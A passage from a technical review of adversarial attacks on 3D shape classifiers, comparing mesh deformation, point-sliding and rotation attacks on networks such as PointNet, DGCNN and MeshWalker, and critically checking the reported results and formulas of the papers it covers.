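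To attack a new shape, Rampini and colleagues keep ρ fixed and deform the shape until its eigenvalues match, without using the classifier. The attack worked on 80.8% of unseen CoMA faces against PointNet and 49.2% against ChebyNet. The deformation has to be smooth because different shapes can have the same eigenvalues. In one test, a method without this restriction matched the eigenvalues but recovered the wrong shape. Rampini and colleagues couldn't find one perturbation that worked on both faces and animals.

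### The random-walk attack

The attack by Belder and colleagues takes ordinary white-box gradient steps, but on a network with MeshWalker's architecture that is trained to imitate the target. Because this network learns from the target's full probability vectors, it can represent how close the target came to predicting another class.

Each iteration draws a random walk on the mesh and runs the imitator on it. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true label and the prediction, which here equals the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. The attack computes a gradient for every vertex on the walk and moves that vertex by 0.01 times its gradient. The next iteration draws a new walk on the altered mesh. The attack stops after the imitator has misclassified a few walks.

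In the paper's text, the vertices move against the gradient, but its formula adds the gradient. The formula is right for an untargeted attack, since moving against the gradient of this loss would make the true class more likely.

The attack has no distance penalty or budget. It limits the damage to the shape by taking a short step and by spreading the changes over the surface through successive walks. On SHREC11, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 16.0% for MeshWalker, from 98.6% to 14.8% for MeshCNN and from 99.7% to 18.3% for PD-MeshNet, a network that combines edge and face features. The imitator has to be trained on the network being attacked. When the attack on MeshCNN used the imitator trained on MeshWalker, accuracy fell only to 51%.

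Belder and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.036 for their random-walk attack on SMAL, compared with 0.077 for Mariani and colleagues and 0.036 for Rampini and colleagues. They appear to have swapped the two earlier figures, since Rampini and colleagues' table lists 0.036 for Mariani and colleagues and 0.077 for their own attack. If so, the random-walk attack has the same distortion as Mariani and colleagues' band-limited attack from 2020.

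Belder and colleagues also ran a user study with 79 participants, who each saw between 44 and 62 pairs of original and attacked SHREC11 meshes. For each pair, participants chose one of three answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Both meshes belong to the original class | 69% |
| One mesh belongs to the class the network predicted | 4% |
| One mesh is noisy compared with the other | 27% |

The 4% is good evidence that the attack rarely changed what people took the object to be. The study is weaker evidence about whether the noise was visible, because the first and third answers overlap. Someone who noticed noise but still recognised a gorilla could have chosen either. The paper also says that an average of 53 people saw each result and that the study covered all 600 meshes. Both cannot be true, because there were at most 79 × 62 = 4,898 judgements, or about eight per mesh. Since 53 is midway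 between 44 and 62, it is probably the average number of pairs that each person saw.

Participants noticed noise most often on man-made objects with straight lines and sharp corners, and scissors did worst. The L2 distances don't reflect this. In the attacks on MeshCNN, people judged the flamingos more favourably than the scissors, even though the flamingos' average distance was larger (0.169 compared with 0.147).

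### Bounded steps and TPAM

*D3AdvM* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) moves vertices directly. Kang and colleagues describe the attack as a gradient-based search for new vertex positions that keeps the distortion within a bound, much as PGD does for point clouds. They object that such a bound limits the total distortion but not where it occurs, which matters because people notice a dent in a flat board more easily than the same dent in hair.

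Their own attack, TPAM, adds three penalties to the misclassification loss:

| Term | What it averages | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Squared change in each edge's length | 1 |
| Normal | Squared length of the change in each face's unit normal | 0.1 |
| Context | Squared change in each vertex's offset from the average of its neighbours | 10 |

All three terms compare the altered mesh with the original, so an unaltered mesh has no penalty, whereas the Laplacian term in Mesh Attack penalises sharp features that were already there. *SAGA* (Stolik, Lang and Avidan, 2022) had used nearly the same three terms against a mesh autoencoder, which compresses a shape and then reconstructs it. The attack perturbs low-frequency patterns so that the network reconstructs a different object, such as a cube from a slightly altered sphere.

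Suppose a vertex on a flat patch has six evenly spaced neighbours 0.05 away and moves by 0.0156. The table compares the terms' weighted contributions, each multiplied by 1,000 and by the number of vertices in the mesh.

| Movement | Edge | Normal | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 0.01 | 35.5 | 2.8 |
| Sideways, towards a neighbour | 0.24 | 0 | 2.8 |

The normal term dominates for the bump but is zero for the sideways movement. The context term is about the same for both. The edge term responds mainly to stretching and contributes little in either case at these weights.

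TPAM also varies the step size over the surface. It describes each vertex by six numbers, its position and its normal, and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which groups the vertices into eight clusters. Each cluster k has a variance S_k, which the method takes as a measure of geometric complexity, and receives the weight

ν_k = 1 − S_k/(largest S).

Each time it moves the vertices, TPAM adjusts every region's step size by gradient descent on the weighted penalties. A flat region has a weight near 1, so distortion there shortens its next step, but the region with the largest variance has a weight of zero, so its own distortion doesn't shorten its step. Variance is an imperfect measure of complexity because it includes position, so a large flat panel can have a higher variance than a small, gently curved part.

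The printed vertex update subtracts the gradient of the misclassification loss and then adds the penalty itself. The penalty is a single number, and adding it to every coordinate wouldn't make sense, so the code presumably uses the gradient of the sum of the loss and the penalty.

### Six attacks on MeshWalker

Kang and colleagues compared six attacks on MeshWalker using the 120 test meshes in SHREC11. The attacks used gradients from MeshWalker itself, so this is a white-box test. The last column shows accuracy averaged over bounds from 0 to 0.02, and lower values mean a stronger attack.

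| Attack | Accuracy at L2 bound 0.02 | Meshes still correct | Average over bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.17% | 119 | |
| Band-limited (Mariani and colleagues) | 75.83% | 91 | 83.04% |
| Spectral (Rampini and colleagues) | 47.50% | 57 | 65.17% |
| Bounded vertices (Xu and colleagues) | 29.17% | 35 | 58.46% |
| Mesh Attack | 25.83% | 31 | 60.58% |
| Random walk (Belder and colleagues) | 25.00% | 30 | 53.67% |
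| TPAM | 16.67% | 20 | 48.63% |

TPAM's lead over the random-walk attack is ten meshes, or 8.33 percentage points, although the text gives 9.33. If the two results were from independent samples, a gap this size could plausibly be due to chance. Both attacks used the same meshes, so a paired comparison could be more decisive, but it would require the results for each mesh. TPAM has no advantage at small bounds, which Kang and colleagues attribute to its focus on complex regions, where a small change may not be enough.

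Kang and colleagues used the published code for the random-walk attack but reimplemented the other four baselines because their code wasn't available. The band-limited attack's weak result may therefore partly reflect the reimplementation rather than Mariani and colleagues' method. The L2 bound may also have put the attack at a disadvantage. In Mariani and colleagues' targeted attacks, smooth changes moved vertices about 1.4 to 2.8 times as far as jagged ones, and an L2 bound restricts that distance. In their untargeted attacks, which are closer to Kang and colleagues' test, the ratio was only 0.7 to 1.3, so the disadvantage may be small.

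The stopping rule may matter too. TPAM's algorithm stops as soon as a step exceeds the bound and returns the previous mesh, whereas PGD would project the change back within the bound and continue. Kang and colleagues say that all the attacks shared the same termination requirements. If so, the test measured whether each attack found a misclassification before it first exceeded the bound, and some that failed might have succeeded with more steps within it.

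The size of the permitted change is also uncertain, because Kang and colleagues don't specify whether the bound of 0.02 applies to the norm of the whole change or to an average per vertex. If all vertices move equally on a closed mesh with 500 faces and about 250 vertices, each can move only 0.0013 under the first reading and about 16 times as far under the second. They call this level of distortion visually acceptable on the basis of a user study, but don't describe the study.

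Their ablation gives little evidence about which penalty matters. Accuracy stayed between 19.17% and 22.50%, a difference of four meshes, whether they used one, two or all three penalties, and they included no version without any. They chose eight regions because that number gave the lowest accuracy when they attacked MeshCNN on SHREC11. If that test used the same 120 meshes as the main comparison, TPAM benefited from being tuned on its test set.

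## Sliding sampled points over an unedited mesh

An attacker who is not allowed to move the mesh's vertices can still choose where on the surface the sampled points lie. Cengiz and colleagues do this in ε-Mesh Attack, which they tested on networks that recognise facial expressions. Every point stays on the original surface, so the cloud still represents the same face, but some areas become denser and others sparser. The attacker needs the network's gradients, the mesh, and control over the point array fed to the network.

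### One step in one triangle

The attack starts with one point per triangle, placed at the barycentre (the average of the three corners). At each step, it computes the gradient g of the loss at each point and removes the part along the triangle's unit normal n, which leaves g − (g · n)n. It then moves the point by α times the remaining gradient. SI-Adv also removes the normal part of the gradient, but it estimates the planes from neighbouring points, whereas this attack gets them exactly from the mesh.

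If the point leaves its triangle, the attack brings it back in one of two ways. Perpendicular projection moves it to the nearest point of the triangle. Central projection moves it straight towards the triangle's barycentre until it reaches an edge.

For example, suppose a triangle has corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the gradient is (0.3, 0.1, 0.5) and α = 2. The normal lies along the z-axis, so removing the normal component of the gradient leaves (0.3, 0.1, 0). The point moves from the barycentre (0.333, 0.333, 0) to (0.933, 0.533, 0), which is outside the triangle because x + y exceeds 1. Perpendicular projection returns it to (0.7, 0.3, 0), and central projection to (0.583, 0.417, 0). The table continues the example with the same gradient. The rise in loss is the linear estimate g · (movement from the start).

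| Step | Perpendicular | Rise in loss | Central | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.107 | (0.583, 0.417, 0) | 0.083 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.147 | (0.583, 0.417, 0) | 0.083 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.167 | (0.583, 0.417, 0) | 0.083 |

Perpendicular projection reaches the corner (1, 0, 0), the best position in the triangle for this gradient. Central projection stops making progress after one step, because the point then lies on the line from the barycentre in the direction of the gradient. Each further step moves the point along that line, and the projection returns it to the same place. On a real network the gradient changes from step to step, which can let the point move again, but central projection still wastes movement along the edges.

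The parameter ε, between 0 and 1, shrinks the permitted triangle around its barycentre. With ε = 0.5, perpendicular projection in the first step gives (0.617, 0.217, 0). Unlike the ε of an ordinary PGD attack, which is a distance, this ε is a proportion, so the same value permits larger movements in larger triangles.

### The same constraint in a Carlini-Wagner attack

The C&W attack on images keeps pixels valid by writing each one as a tanh of a free variable. Similarly, a softmax of three free variables can keep a sampled point inside its triangle by giving the weights for averaging the triangle's corners. The construction below is derived for this report and is not a published attack. Mesh Attack, from *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, also writes points as weighted averages of corners, but it moves the corners.

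Give each point three free numbers z_1, z_2 and z_3, and let

w_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)), and p = w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + w_3·v_3,

where v_1, v_2 and v_3 are the corners. The weights are positive and sum to one, so p always lies inside the triangle, and z = (0, 0, 0) puts it at the barycentre. The attacker then minimises

f(P) + λ · Σ ‖p_i − p_i0‖²

over the z values of all points, where f is the margin loss, P is the cloud and p_i0 is the starting position of point i. The search for λ works as before. A triangle is flat, so the straight-line distance in the penalty is also the distance along the surface.

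If g is now the gradient of f at p, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂z_k = w_k · g · (v_k − p).

The vector v_k − p lies in the triangle's plane, so the normal part of g drops out without a separate projection. In the earlier example, the attacker wanted to raise a loss with gradient (0.3, 0.1, 0.5), so g is the negative of that vector. The derivatives at the barycentre are then 0.044, −0.056 and 0.011, and a descent step increases the weight of the corner (1, 0, 0). A step of 20 times the gradient moves the point to about (0.715, 0.188, 0).

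The substitution has the same weakness as tanh. A point can approach a corner but never reach it, and the derivatives shrink as it nears the corner, so a point that moves toward the wrong corner early on moves away only slowly. The constraint can also make success impossible. In the toy classifier, suppose (1, 0) comes from the triangle with corners (1.2, 0), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.8, −0.3). The point can't slide left of x = 0.8, so Z_A stays at 0.8 or more. If the triangle around (0, 0.6) reaches only to y = 0.7, the prediction stays A for every λ.

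### Results on facial expressions

Cengiz and colleagues trained PointNet and DGCNN on three datasets. CoMA has 12 expressions and a test set of 120 meshes from two people. Bosphorus has six emotions and FaceWarehouse has 20 poses, with 14 and 24 people in their test sets, respectively. Each cloud has about 4,000 points in CoMA and 12,000 in the other two. The untargeted attacks ran for 250 steps with ε = 1. The table gives accuracy before and after the attacks.

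| Network | Dataset | Clean | Central | Perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | CoMA | 71.67% | 0.83% | 0% |
| PointNet | Bosphorus | 60.71% | 19.04% | 7.14% |
| PointNet | FaceWarehouse | 88.96% | 14.38% | 1.67% |
| DGCNN | CoMA | 79.17% | 5.83% | 0.83% |
| DGCNN | Bosphorus | 69.04% | 3.57% | 0% |
| DGCNN | FaceWarehouse | 98.96% | 0.21% | 0% |

Two PGD attacks, one with a per-coordinate limit of 0.01 and one with an L2 limit of 1.25, reduced accuracy to zero in all six cases. Perpendicular projection reduced it nearly as much, and always more than central projection did, as the worked example would suggest.

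According to the abstract, the perpendicular attack confuses DGCNN 99.72% of the time and PointNet 97.06%. These figures are 100% minus the average accuracy under attack, so they include faces that the networks misclassified before the attack. If the attack never corrected a mistake, the average success rates on correctly classified faces were about 99.6% and 95.4%. The CoMA result is also based on less independent data than the count of 120 meshes suggests, because the test set contains five neighbouring frames from each of 24 recordings.

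The networks were trained on barycentres, so their training data may not have included points elsewhere in the triangles. Moving each point to a random position in its triangle would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of an unfamiliar sampling pattern, but Cengiz and colleagues don't report accuracy under this control.

### The exception on Bosphorus

PointNet kept 7.14% accuracy on Bosphorus, or six faces out of 84. Bosphorus provides scanned points but no meshes, so Cengiz and colleagues estimated the surfaces with Poisson reconstruction. Points that stay on an estimated mesh may still lie off the real face, which weakens the guarantee. Cengiz and colleagues blame reconstruction errors for the weaker result, but DGCNN's accuracy fell to zero on the same meshes, and PointNet also resisted the central attack on FaceWarehouse, where the meshes came with the dataset.

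Max pooling may explain more of the pattern. The main pooling layer in a standard PointNet has 1,024 channels, and each takes its maximum from one point, so at least 91% of the points in a 12,000-point cloud supply no maximum. The true share is probably higher, because *Learning to Sample* (2018) reports an average of 429 critical points in ModelNet40 clouds of 1,024. Points that supply no maximum get no gradient except through the alignment networks. In DGCNN, moving a point also changes its neighbours' features, which gives the attacker more ways to affect the output.

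Research on generative networks supports this explanation indirectly. *Rethinking Sampling in 3D Point Cloud Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) tested whether networks could tell apart clouds of the same shapes sampled in two ways. It classifies max-pooled PointNet as insensitive to the sampling pattern, and PointNet++ and DGCNN as oversensitive. Alonso and colleagues likewise argue that point-cloud networks learn to use sampling density as evidence about the class, but they perturb clouds with random rotation and jitter, so their experiments don't isolate density.

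### Distances compared with PGD

On average across the six cases, the attacks by Cengiz and colleagues moved points less than PGD did. The researchers don't give the units of the Chamfer measure.

| Attack | L2 norm | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, per-coordinate limit | 1.28 | 212.22 |
| PGD, L2 limit | 0.97 | 120.21 |
| ε-Mesh, perpendicular | 0.71 | 71.53 |
| ε-Mesh, central | 0.63 | 53.36 |

The paper concludes that its attacks perturb points at least 1.5 times less than PGD, but the perpendicular attack's L2 norm is only 1.37 times smaller than that of PGD with an L2 limit.

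The comparison is also unfair to PGD, which ran for 250 steps although, according to the same paper, it needed only about five to bring accuracy to zero. With the listed step size of 0.05, five steps of the L2 version would change a cloud by at most 0.25 if it started from the clean cloud. PGD could therefore have fooled the networks while moving the points less in total than ε-Mesh Attack, whose advantage is that it keeps the points on the surface.

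The paper provides only pictures as evidence of whether people would notice the change. Sliding leaves the shape intact, but the uneven point density could still be visible.

### Everyday objects

Cengiz and colleagues believe that theirs is the first attack to use the mesh alongside the point cloud. But Liu and colleagues had included one in their 2019 experiments under the name gradient projection. It moves each point by the iterated whole-cloud step, projects it onto the plane of the triangle it was sampled from, and clips it to that triangle's edges. The results on objects were much weaker than those on faces:

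| Network and dataset | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet, 40 classes | 90.1% | 26.0% |
| PointNet++, 40 classes | 96.4% | 24.5% |
| PointNet, 16 distinctive classes | 74.2% | 4.3% |
| PointNet++, 16 distinctive classes | 92.2% | 4.6% |

The attack took only 10 steps, compared with 250 on the faces, and Cengiz and colleagues say their method is weak with few steps. Larger steps didn't help much either, and success on the 40 classes levelled off at 30% to 40% as ε increased.

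The drop from about 25% to under 5% on the distinctive classes suggests that sliding works mainly when the classes are already similar. A chair and a stool may differ by little more than a few critical points, and two expressions on the same face differ by small movements of the skin. Sliding points over a car is much less likely to make a network classify it as a person. The near-total success on faces may therefore not be typical of shape classifiers.

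### The size of the triangles

The triangulation limits how far the attacker can move each point, even though it isn't an input to the point-cloud network. A point that starts at its triangle's barycentre can move at most two thirds of the length of the triangle's longest median (the line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side). Splitting every triangle into four by joining the midpoints of its sides halves this distance without changing the surface. A square table top may consist of only two triangles, in which case a point can slide across half the table.

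On the face meshes, the triangles let points move about as far as PGD does. If a face scaled to the unit sphere has an area of about 4 and roughly equilateral triangles, each point can move about 0.028 with 4,000 triangles and 0.016 with 12,000. PGD's per-coordinate limit of 0.01 lets it move a point by up to 0.017. So whether the paper's bounds are tighter than PGD's, as it claims, depends on the mesh.

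Taking one point per triangle also samples CAD models poorly. A cube would get 12 points, none near its corners. Liu and colleagues avoided this by sampling 1,024 points from each object, so a large triangle could hold many.

Letting points cross from one triangle to the next would remove the dependence on triangle size. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* does this by projecting points onto the whole surface, which it estimates from the cloud itself. Points may also sit up to τ away from the surface, so they strictly slide along it only when τ = 0. With τ = 0.05 and 20 steps, the attack succeeded on 89.8% of objects against PointNet, 98.8% against PointNet++ and 34.5% against DGCNN. The improvement over the 2019 results can't be attributed to crossing edges alone, because the points could also leave the surface. The low rate on DGCNN doesn't show that it is insensitive to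 sampling, since a gradient attack without projection also succeeded on only 42.0% of objects against it.

### Pulling points towards the surface

Later work has mostly relaxed the constraint that points stay on the surface. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2024) trains a denoising network to predict the direction back to the surface from any position in space. At each step, the attack adds this direction to the gradient direction, with a weight that grows with the point's distance from its starting position. The attack needs no mesh, but it doesn't guarantee that a point ends on the surface.

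Against PointNet on ModelNet40, the attack succeeded on every cloud with or without the field. The field cut the Chamfer measure from 2.27 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ and the L2 norm from 0.72 to 0.37. Reversing the field, so that it pushed points away from the surface, made both measures higher than they were with no field. Adding the field to SI-Adv reduced the Hausdorff distance by about a third. The field did not lower the success rate, whereas strict projection had cut success on the same dataset from 90.1% to 26.0%. The two studies used different attacks and numbers of steps, but the contrast suggests that even small movements off the surface greatly help an attacker.

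### Who chooses the points

Wen and colleagues point out that resampling the surface easily undoes an attack that only changes the sampling. A defender who has the unedited mesh can resample it to regain the accuracy of a clean sample. Against ε-Mesh Attack, the defender can also recompute the barycentres and recover the original cloud exactly.

A defender who receives only the points has to estimate the surface from them first. The slid points all lie on the true surface, which helps, but the estimate may be wrong in areas that the attack has emptied. Cengiz and colleagues suggest adversarial training and input cleaning as defences but test neither, and they don't test resampling.

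Sliding the points has no effect on MeshCNN, MeshNet or MeshWalker, because they compute their inputs from the vertices V and faces F. ε-Mesh Attack initially places its points at the face centres, which MeshNet also uses, but MeshNet calculates those centres from the vertices, so sliding the points does not change them.

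## Attacks that leave the shape unchanged

Even under a strict ban on editing an object's shape, an attacker can rotate the object if the ban covers only the vertices' relative positions. Translating it achieves little because classifiers usually recentre their input. If the classifier takes images of the object as input, the attacker can also change the object's texture, the lighting or the camera position.

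### A search over three angles

Three angles are enough to describe any rotation. The matrix R = R_z(φ_z) · R_y(φ_y) · R_x(φ_x) turns a point about the x-axis, then the y-axis, then the z-axis. For a fixed cloud p_1, …, p_n, the loss becomes a function of these three numbers:

L(φ_x, φ_y, φ_z) = loss of the classifier on Rp_1, …, Rp_n.

Let q_i = Rp_i be a rotated point and g_i the gradient of the loss there. A small turn by δ about an axis with unit direction a moves q_i by δ · (a × q_i), where × is the cross product. Adding up the effect on all points gives the rate at which the loss changes:

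Σ g_i · (a × q_i) = a · τ, where τ = Σ q_i × g_i.

τ is the torque the gradients would produce if they were forces. For a rotation about the z-axis, the rate is Σ (x_i · g_i,y − y_i · g_i,x), using the coordinates after rotation. The rotation by φ_z is applied last, so its axis is the original z-axis. Later rotations also rotate the axes of earlier ones, so the axis for φ_y is R_z e_y and the axis for φ_x is R_z R_y e_x, where e_x and e_y are the original axis directions.

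Restricting the attack to rotations reduces the gradient of a 1,024-point cloud from 3,072 numbers to three. Any part of a point's gradient g_i that points towards or away from the origin drops out, and the contributions of different points can cancel. This makes rotation a weak attack in principle, but also an easy one to search. A grid with steps of 10 degrees has 36 × 18 × 36 = 23,328 orientations, which an attacker could test without any gradients. If every point could move independently, testing only two values for each coordinate would take 2^3072 tests.

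### Turning the toy classifier

The toy classifier predicts A while the largest x in the cloud exceeds the largest y. Turning the cloud anticlockwise by θ moves (1, 0) to (cos θ, sin θ) and (0, 0.6) to (−0.6 sin θ, 0.6 cos θ). The third point is the midpoint of these two and never determines a maximum. Near the start, class A's lead over B is

cos θ − 0.6 cos θ = 0.4 cos θ.

The lead's derivative, −0.4 sin θ, is zero at θ = 0. The gradient at each point lies along the line from the origin to that point, and a rotation moves the point at right angles to that line. An attacker who starts from the original pose and follows the gradient therefore never moves. But past 31 degrees, the point that started at (1, 0) has the largest y as well as the largest x, so the lead becomes cos θ − sin θ, which is negative past 45 degrees.

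A small push away from zero helps only if it is in the right direction. The table shows the results when an attacker starts at a given angle and takes small steps that reduce A's lead.

| Starting angle | Where the steps lead | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° anticlockwise | Past 45° anticlockwise | B |
| 45° to 180° anticlockwise | No step needed | B |
| 0° to 135° clockwise | 59° clockwise, where A still leads by 0.21 | A |
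| 135° to 180° clockwise | Past 180° | B |

A single random angle changes the prediction 37.5% of the time, and taking gradient steps from a random start does so 62.5% of the time. With three random angles or three random starts, the rates rise to 75.6% and 94.7%, respectively. Restarts added almost nothing to Topo-ADV, which moves individual points, but a rotation attack needs them because it has so few directions to move in when it gets stuck. The original pose may be an especially poor starting point on a real network too, because training on upright objects lowers the loss there.

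### Exact rotations and near-rotations

In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested two attacks. Thompson Sampling Isometry (TSI) is a black-box search over exact isometries, which in the main experiments are all rotations. Combined Targeted Restricted Isometry (CTRI) is a white-box attack that starts from a rotation and then deforms the object.

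TSI divides the range of each rotation angle into four parts, which gives 64 boxes. For each box, it keeps a probability distribution over the chance that a rotation from that box will fool the classifier. At each attempt, it draws one value from each distribution, picks the box with the highest draw, and tries a random rotation from that box. It then uses the result to update the box's distribution, and it keeps the updated distributions when it moves to the next cloud.

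CTRI takes the best rotation that TSI finds in up to 50 attempts. If that rotation fails, CTRI adjusts all nine entries of the matrix A by gradient descent on

σ(AᵀA − I) + λ · (margin loss).

Here σ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The first term equals the largest relative change in any squared length, so it is zero for an exact rotation and positive if A stretches or squashes the object. Penalising the term doesn't force it to zero, and the matrices that CTRI produces in this second stage are not exact rotations.

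Zhao and colleagues attacked PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and RS-CNN, a convolutional network for point clouds. They trained the networks on ModelNet40 clouds of 2,048 points, randomly rotated about the vertical axis, so the training data included no tilted objects. The table counts only clouds that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Network | TSI, 1 attempt | TSI, 10 attempts | CTRI, 50 steps | Largest σ | CTRI, 1,000 steps | Largest σ |
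|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.69% | 98.28% | 99.66% | 0.064 | 100% | 1.11 |
| PointNet++ | 83.74% | 95.66% | 98.11% | 0.055 | 98.88% | 1.00 |
| DGCNN | 79.57% | 97.33% | 98.28% | 0.066 | 99.45% | 0.99 |
| RS-CNN | 85.68% | 96.81% | 98.38% | 0.068 | 99.33% | 0.84 |

The paper's highest success rates for the white-box attack and its smallest deformations come from different experiments. After 50 gradient steps, the success rate was at least 98.11%, σ never exceeded 0.068, and lengths changed by at most about 3.5%. After 1,000 steps, the success rate was 98.88–100%, but σ reached 1.11, enough to stretch an object by 45% in one direction.

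Most of these successes needed no deformation. Zhao and colleagues report the average σ over all clouds and over only those that CTRI deformed. The ratio of the two implies that in the 50-step experiment CTRI deformed only about 0.2% to 2% of the clouds, depending on the network, and that trying up to 50 rotations was enough for the rest. CTRI stops as soon as the network predicts any wrong class, so these are untargeted success rates, despite the word "targeted" in its name.

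According to the abstract, the attack also has a success rate above 95% within an "imperceptible rotation range" of ±2.81 degrees. That limit applies only to the three angles of the starting rotation. The results below are for PointNet, with up to 100 TSI attempts and 1,000 gradient steps.

| Limit on each starting angle | TSI | CTRI | Average σ of the deformed clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.197 |
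| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.214 |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 0.139 |
| ±5.63° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 0.246 |
| ±2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 0.356 |

Exact rotations within 2.81 degrees fooled PointNet only 5.5% of the time. The other successful attacks changed the object's shape, so an attacker who has to preserve the shape can't use them. Their average σ was 0.356, which allows a stretch of 16% or a squeeze of 20%, and the largest was 2.605, enough to make an object almost twice as long.

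Large rotations are a weakness, but judging by the single-attempt column, little of it is adversarial in the usual sense. One barely guided guess fools PointNet on 93% of objects, so the network has evidently not learned to recognise tilted shapes, even with its alignment networks.

### Gradient steps on the angles

Wang, Yang and Tao (2022) object in *ART-Point* that CTRI deforms the shape. Their attack instead optimises the three rotation angles directly, so the result is always an exact rotation. It starts from a random rotation. At each step, it computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each angle, then changes the angle with the largest absolute derivative by 0.01 radians in the direction that raises the loss.

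The published derivatives use the fixed x-, y- and z-axes for all three angles, which is correct only for the rotation applied last. For example, a φ_z of 180 degrees reverses the y-axis, so the formula for φ_y has the wrong sign and the step lowers the loss instead of raising it. The formulas would be correct if the code applied each new rotation to the already rotated cloud, but the printed algorithm adds the step to the angle and rebuilds the matrix.

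The attack's ten steps can turn the object by at most 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees), so nearly all of the rotation comes from the random start. In the toy classifier, ten such steps would raise the share of successful starts only from 37.5% to about 40%. On PointNet, the average loss was 5.13 for random rotations and 13.49 for the attack, a surprisingly large increase for such a small rotation. *ART-Point* also describes restarting the attack 20 times but doesn't compare it with the best of 20 random rotations, so the gradient's contribution is hard to judge.

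The attack fooled PointNet on 99.54% of clouds, PointNet++ on 98.96% and DGCNN on 98.51%. Wang, Yang and Tao report that it beat both TSI and CTRI, but the rates they list for those attacks are identical to the ones Zhao and colleagues got when they limited TSI to two attempts and CTRI to seven gradient steps. With 1,000 steps, CTRI had higher success rates than this attack on PointNet and DGCNN, though it was also allowed to stretch the object. The two groups trained separate networks on clouds of different sizes, so a difference of one percentage point between their results is weak evidence that one attack is stronger.

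### Training on the worst rotations

Adversarial training looks for network weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has raised it:

minimise over the weights the average of [maximum over rotations R of the loss on Rp].

Wang, Yang and Tao found that a network trained directly on its own attacked clouds overfitted, so they attacked PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN in advance and stored the rotation angles that fooled them in a "rotation pool", grouped by class. During training, they rotated each object by angles stored for its class. PointNet's accuracy on randomly rotated clouds was 84.3% with the pool and 55.8% without it.

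The table compares this method with training on random rotations. All figures are accuracies on ModelNet40.

| Network and training | Upright | Randomly rotated | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, random rotations | 76.7% | 74.4% | 55.6% |
| PointNet, rotation pool | 85.5% | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| PointNet++, random rotations | 82.3% | 80.1% | 58.9% |
| PointNet++, rotation pool | 88.6% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
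| DGCNN, random rotations | 87.6% | 85.7% | 65.6% |
| DGCNN, rotation pool | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

The last column can't measure the worst case, because after training with the pool, all three networks did better under attack than on random rotations. The attack was therefore producing rotations that were easier than average, possibly because it keeps finding the kinds that filled the pool, which the networks have now learned.

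Another table in the same paper is less favourable, with the attack succeeding on 12.78% of clouds against the pool-trained PointNet. If that share of the correctly classified clouds changed class, accuracy would fall from 85.5% to about 74.6%, not rise to 85.6%. The gain on random rotations is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how well the attack works.

Training on random rotations lowers accuracy by an amount that varies between studies. When Zhao and colleagues rotated all of the training clouds, PointNet's average accuracy fell to 69.47%. Accuracy stayed near 90% when they rotated 10% to 30% of the clouds, but the TSI attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

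### Networks that ignore pose

A classifier is rotation-invariant if f(Rp) = f(p) for every rotation R. Its loss is then the same at all angles, so the gradient with respect to the angles is zero everywhere and no rotation can change a correct prediction, even with restarts. A zero gradient at one pose doesn't prove invariance, because the toy classifier also had a zero gradient at its starting pose, and a larger turn changed the predicted class.

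MeshCNN's invariance comes from its input features. Two triangles that share an edge have four corners, and the six distances between those corners determine the edge's five features, which are three angles and two ratios of lengths. Hanocka and colleagues sort the two inner angles and the two ratios so that the order in which the file lists the triangles doesn't matter. A rotation preserves distances, since ‖Rv − Rw‖ = ‖v − w‖, so it preserves all five features. TSI therefore cannot fool MeshCNN, but CTRI might, because stretching an object changes its angles.

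The other mesh networks lack this protection. MeshWalker's displacements stay the same when the object is moved, but they rotate with it. MeshNet's features include the coordinates of the face centres, which change when the object is moved or rotated.

Some point-cloud networks are also rotation-invariant by design. RIConv and RIConv++ replace coordinates with distances and angles between neighbouring points. Vector Neuron (VN) networks use features that rotate with the object and convert them into invariant ones before classification. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2026) reports tests on 300 objects from ten ModelNet40 classes, rotated in steps of 10 degrees about four kinds of axis, for a total of 144 combinations of axis and angle. VN-PointNet was 87.3% accurate in every combination, and VN-DGCNN was 84.3% accurate in every combination.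 The accuracy of RIConv++ ranged from 90.7% to 94.7%.

They also trained five ordinary networks on a much wider range of rotations than usual. These networks' accuracy hardly depended on the angle either, but it averaged 3.7 (PointMLP) to 10.4 percentage points below RIConv++'s.

An attacker can exploit rotations even when an ordinary network's average accuracy is the same at every angle. If the network is right about 90% of objects at each angle, but a different 90% each time, the attacker can choose a bad angle for each object. If the errors at ten angles were independent, the network would classify only about 35% of objects correctly at all ten. An exactly invariant network fails on the same objects at every angle, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing the angle. Chowdhury and colleagues report accuracy at each angle, but not the share of objects classified correctly at all of them,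 and they don't use gradients to search for bad rotations.

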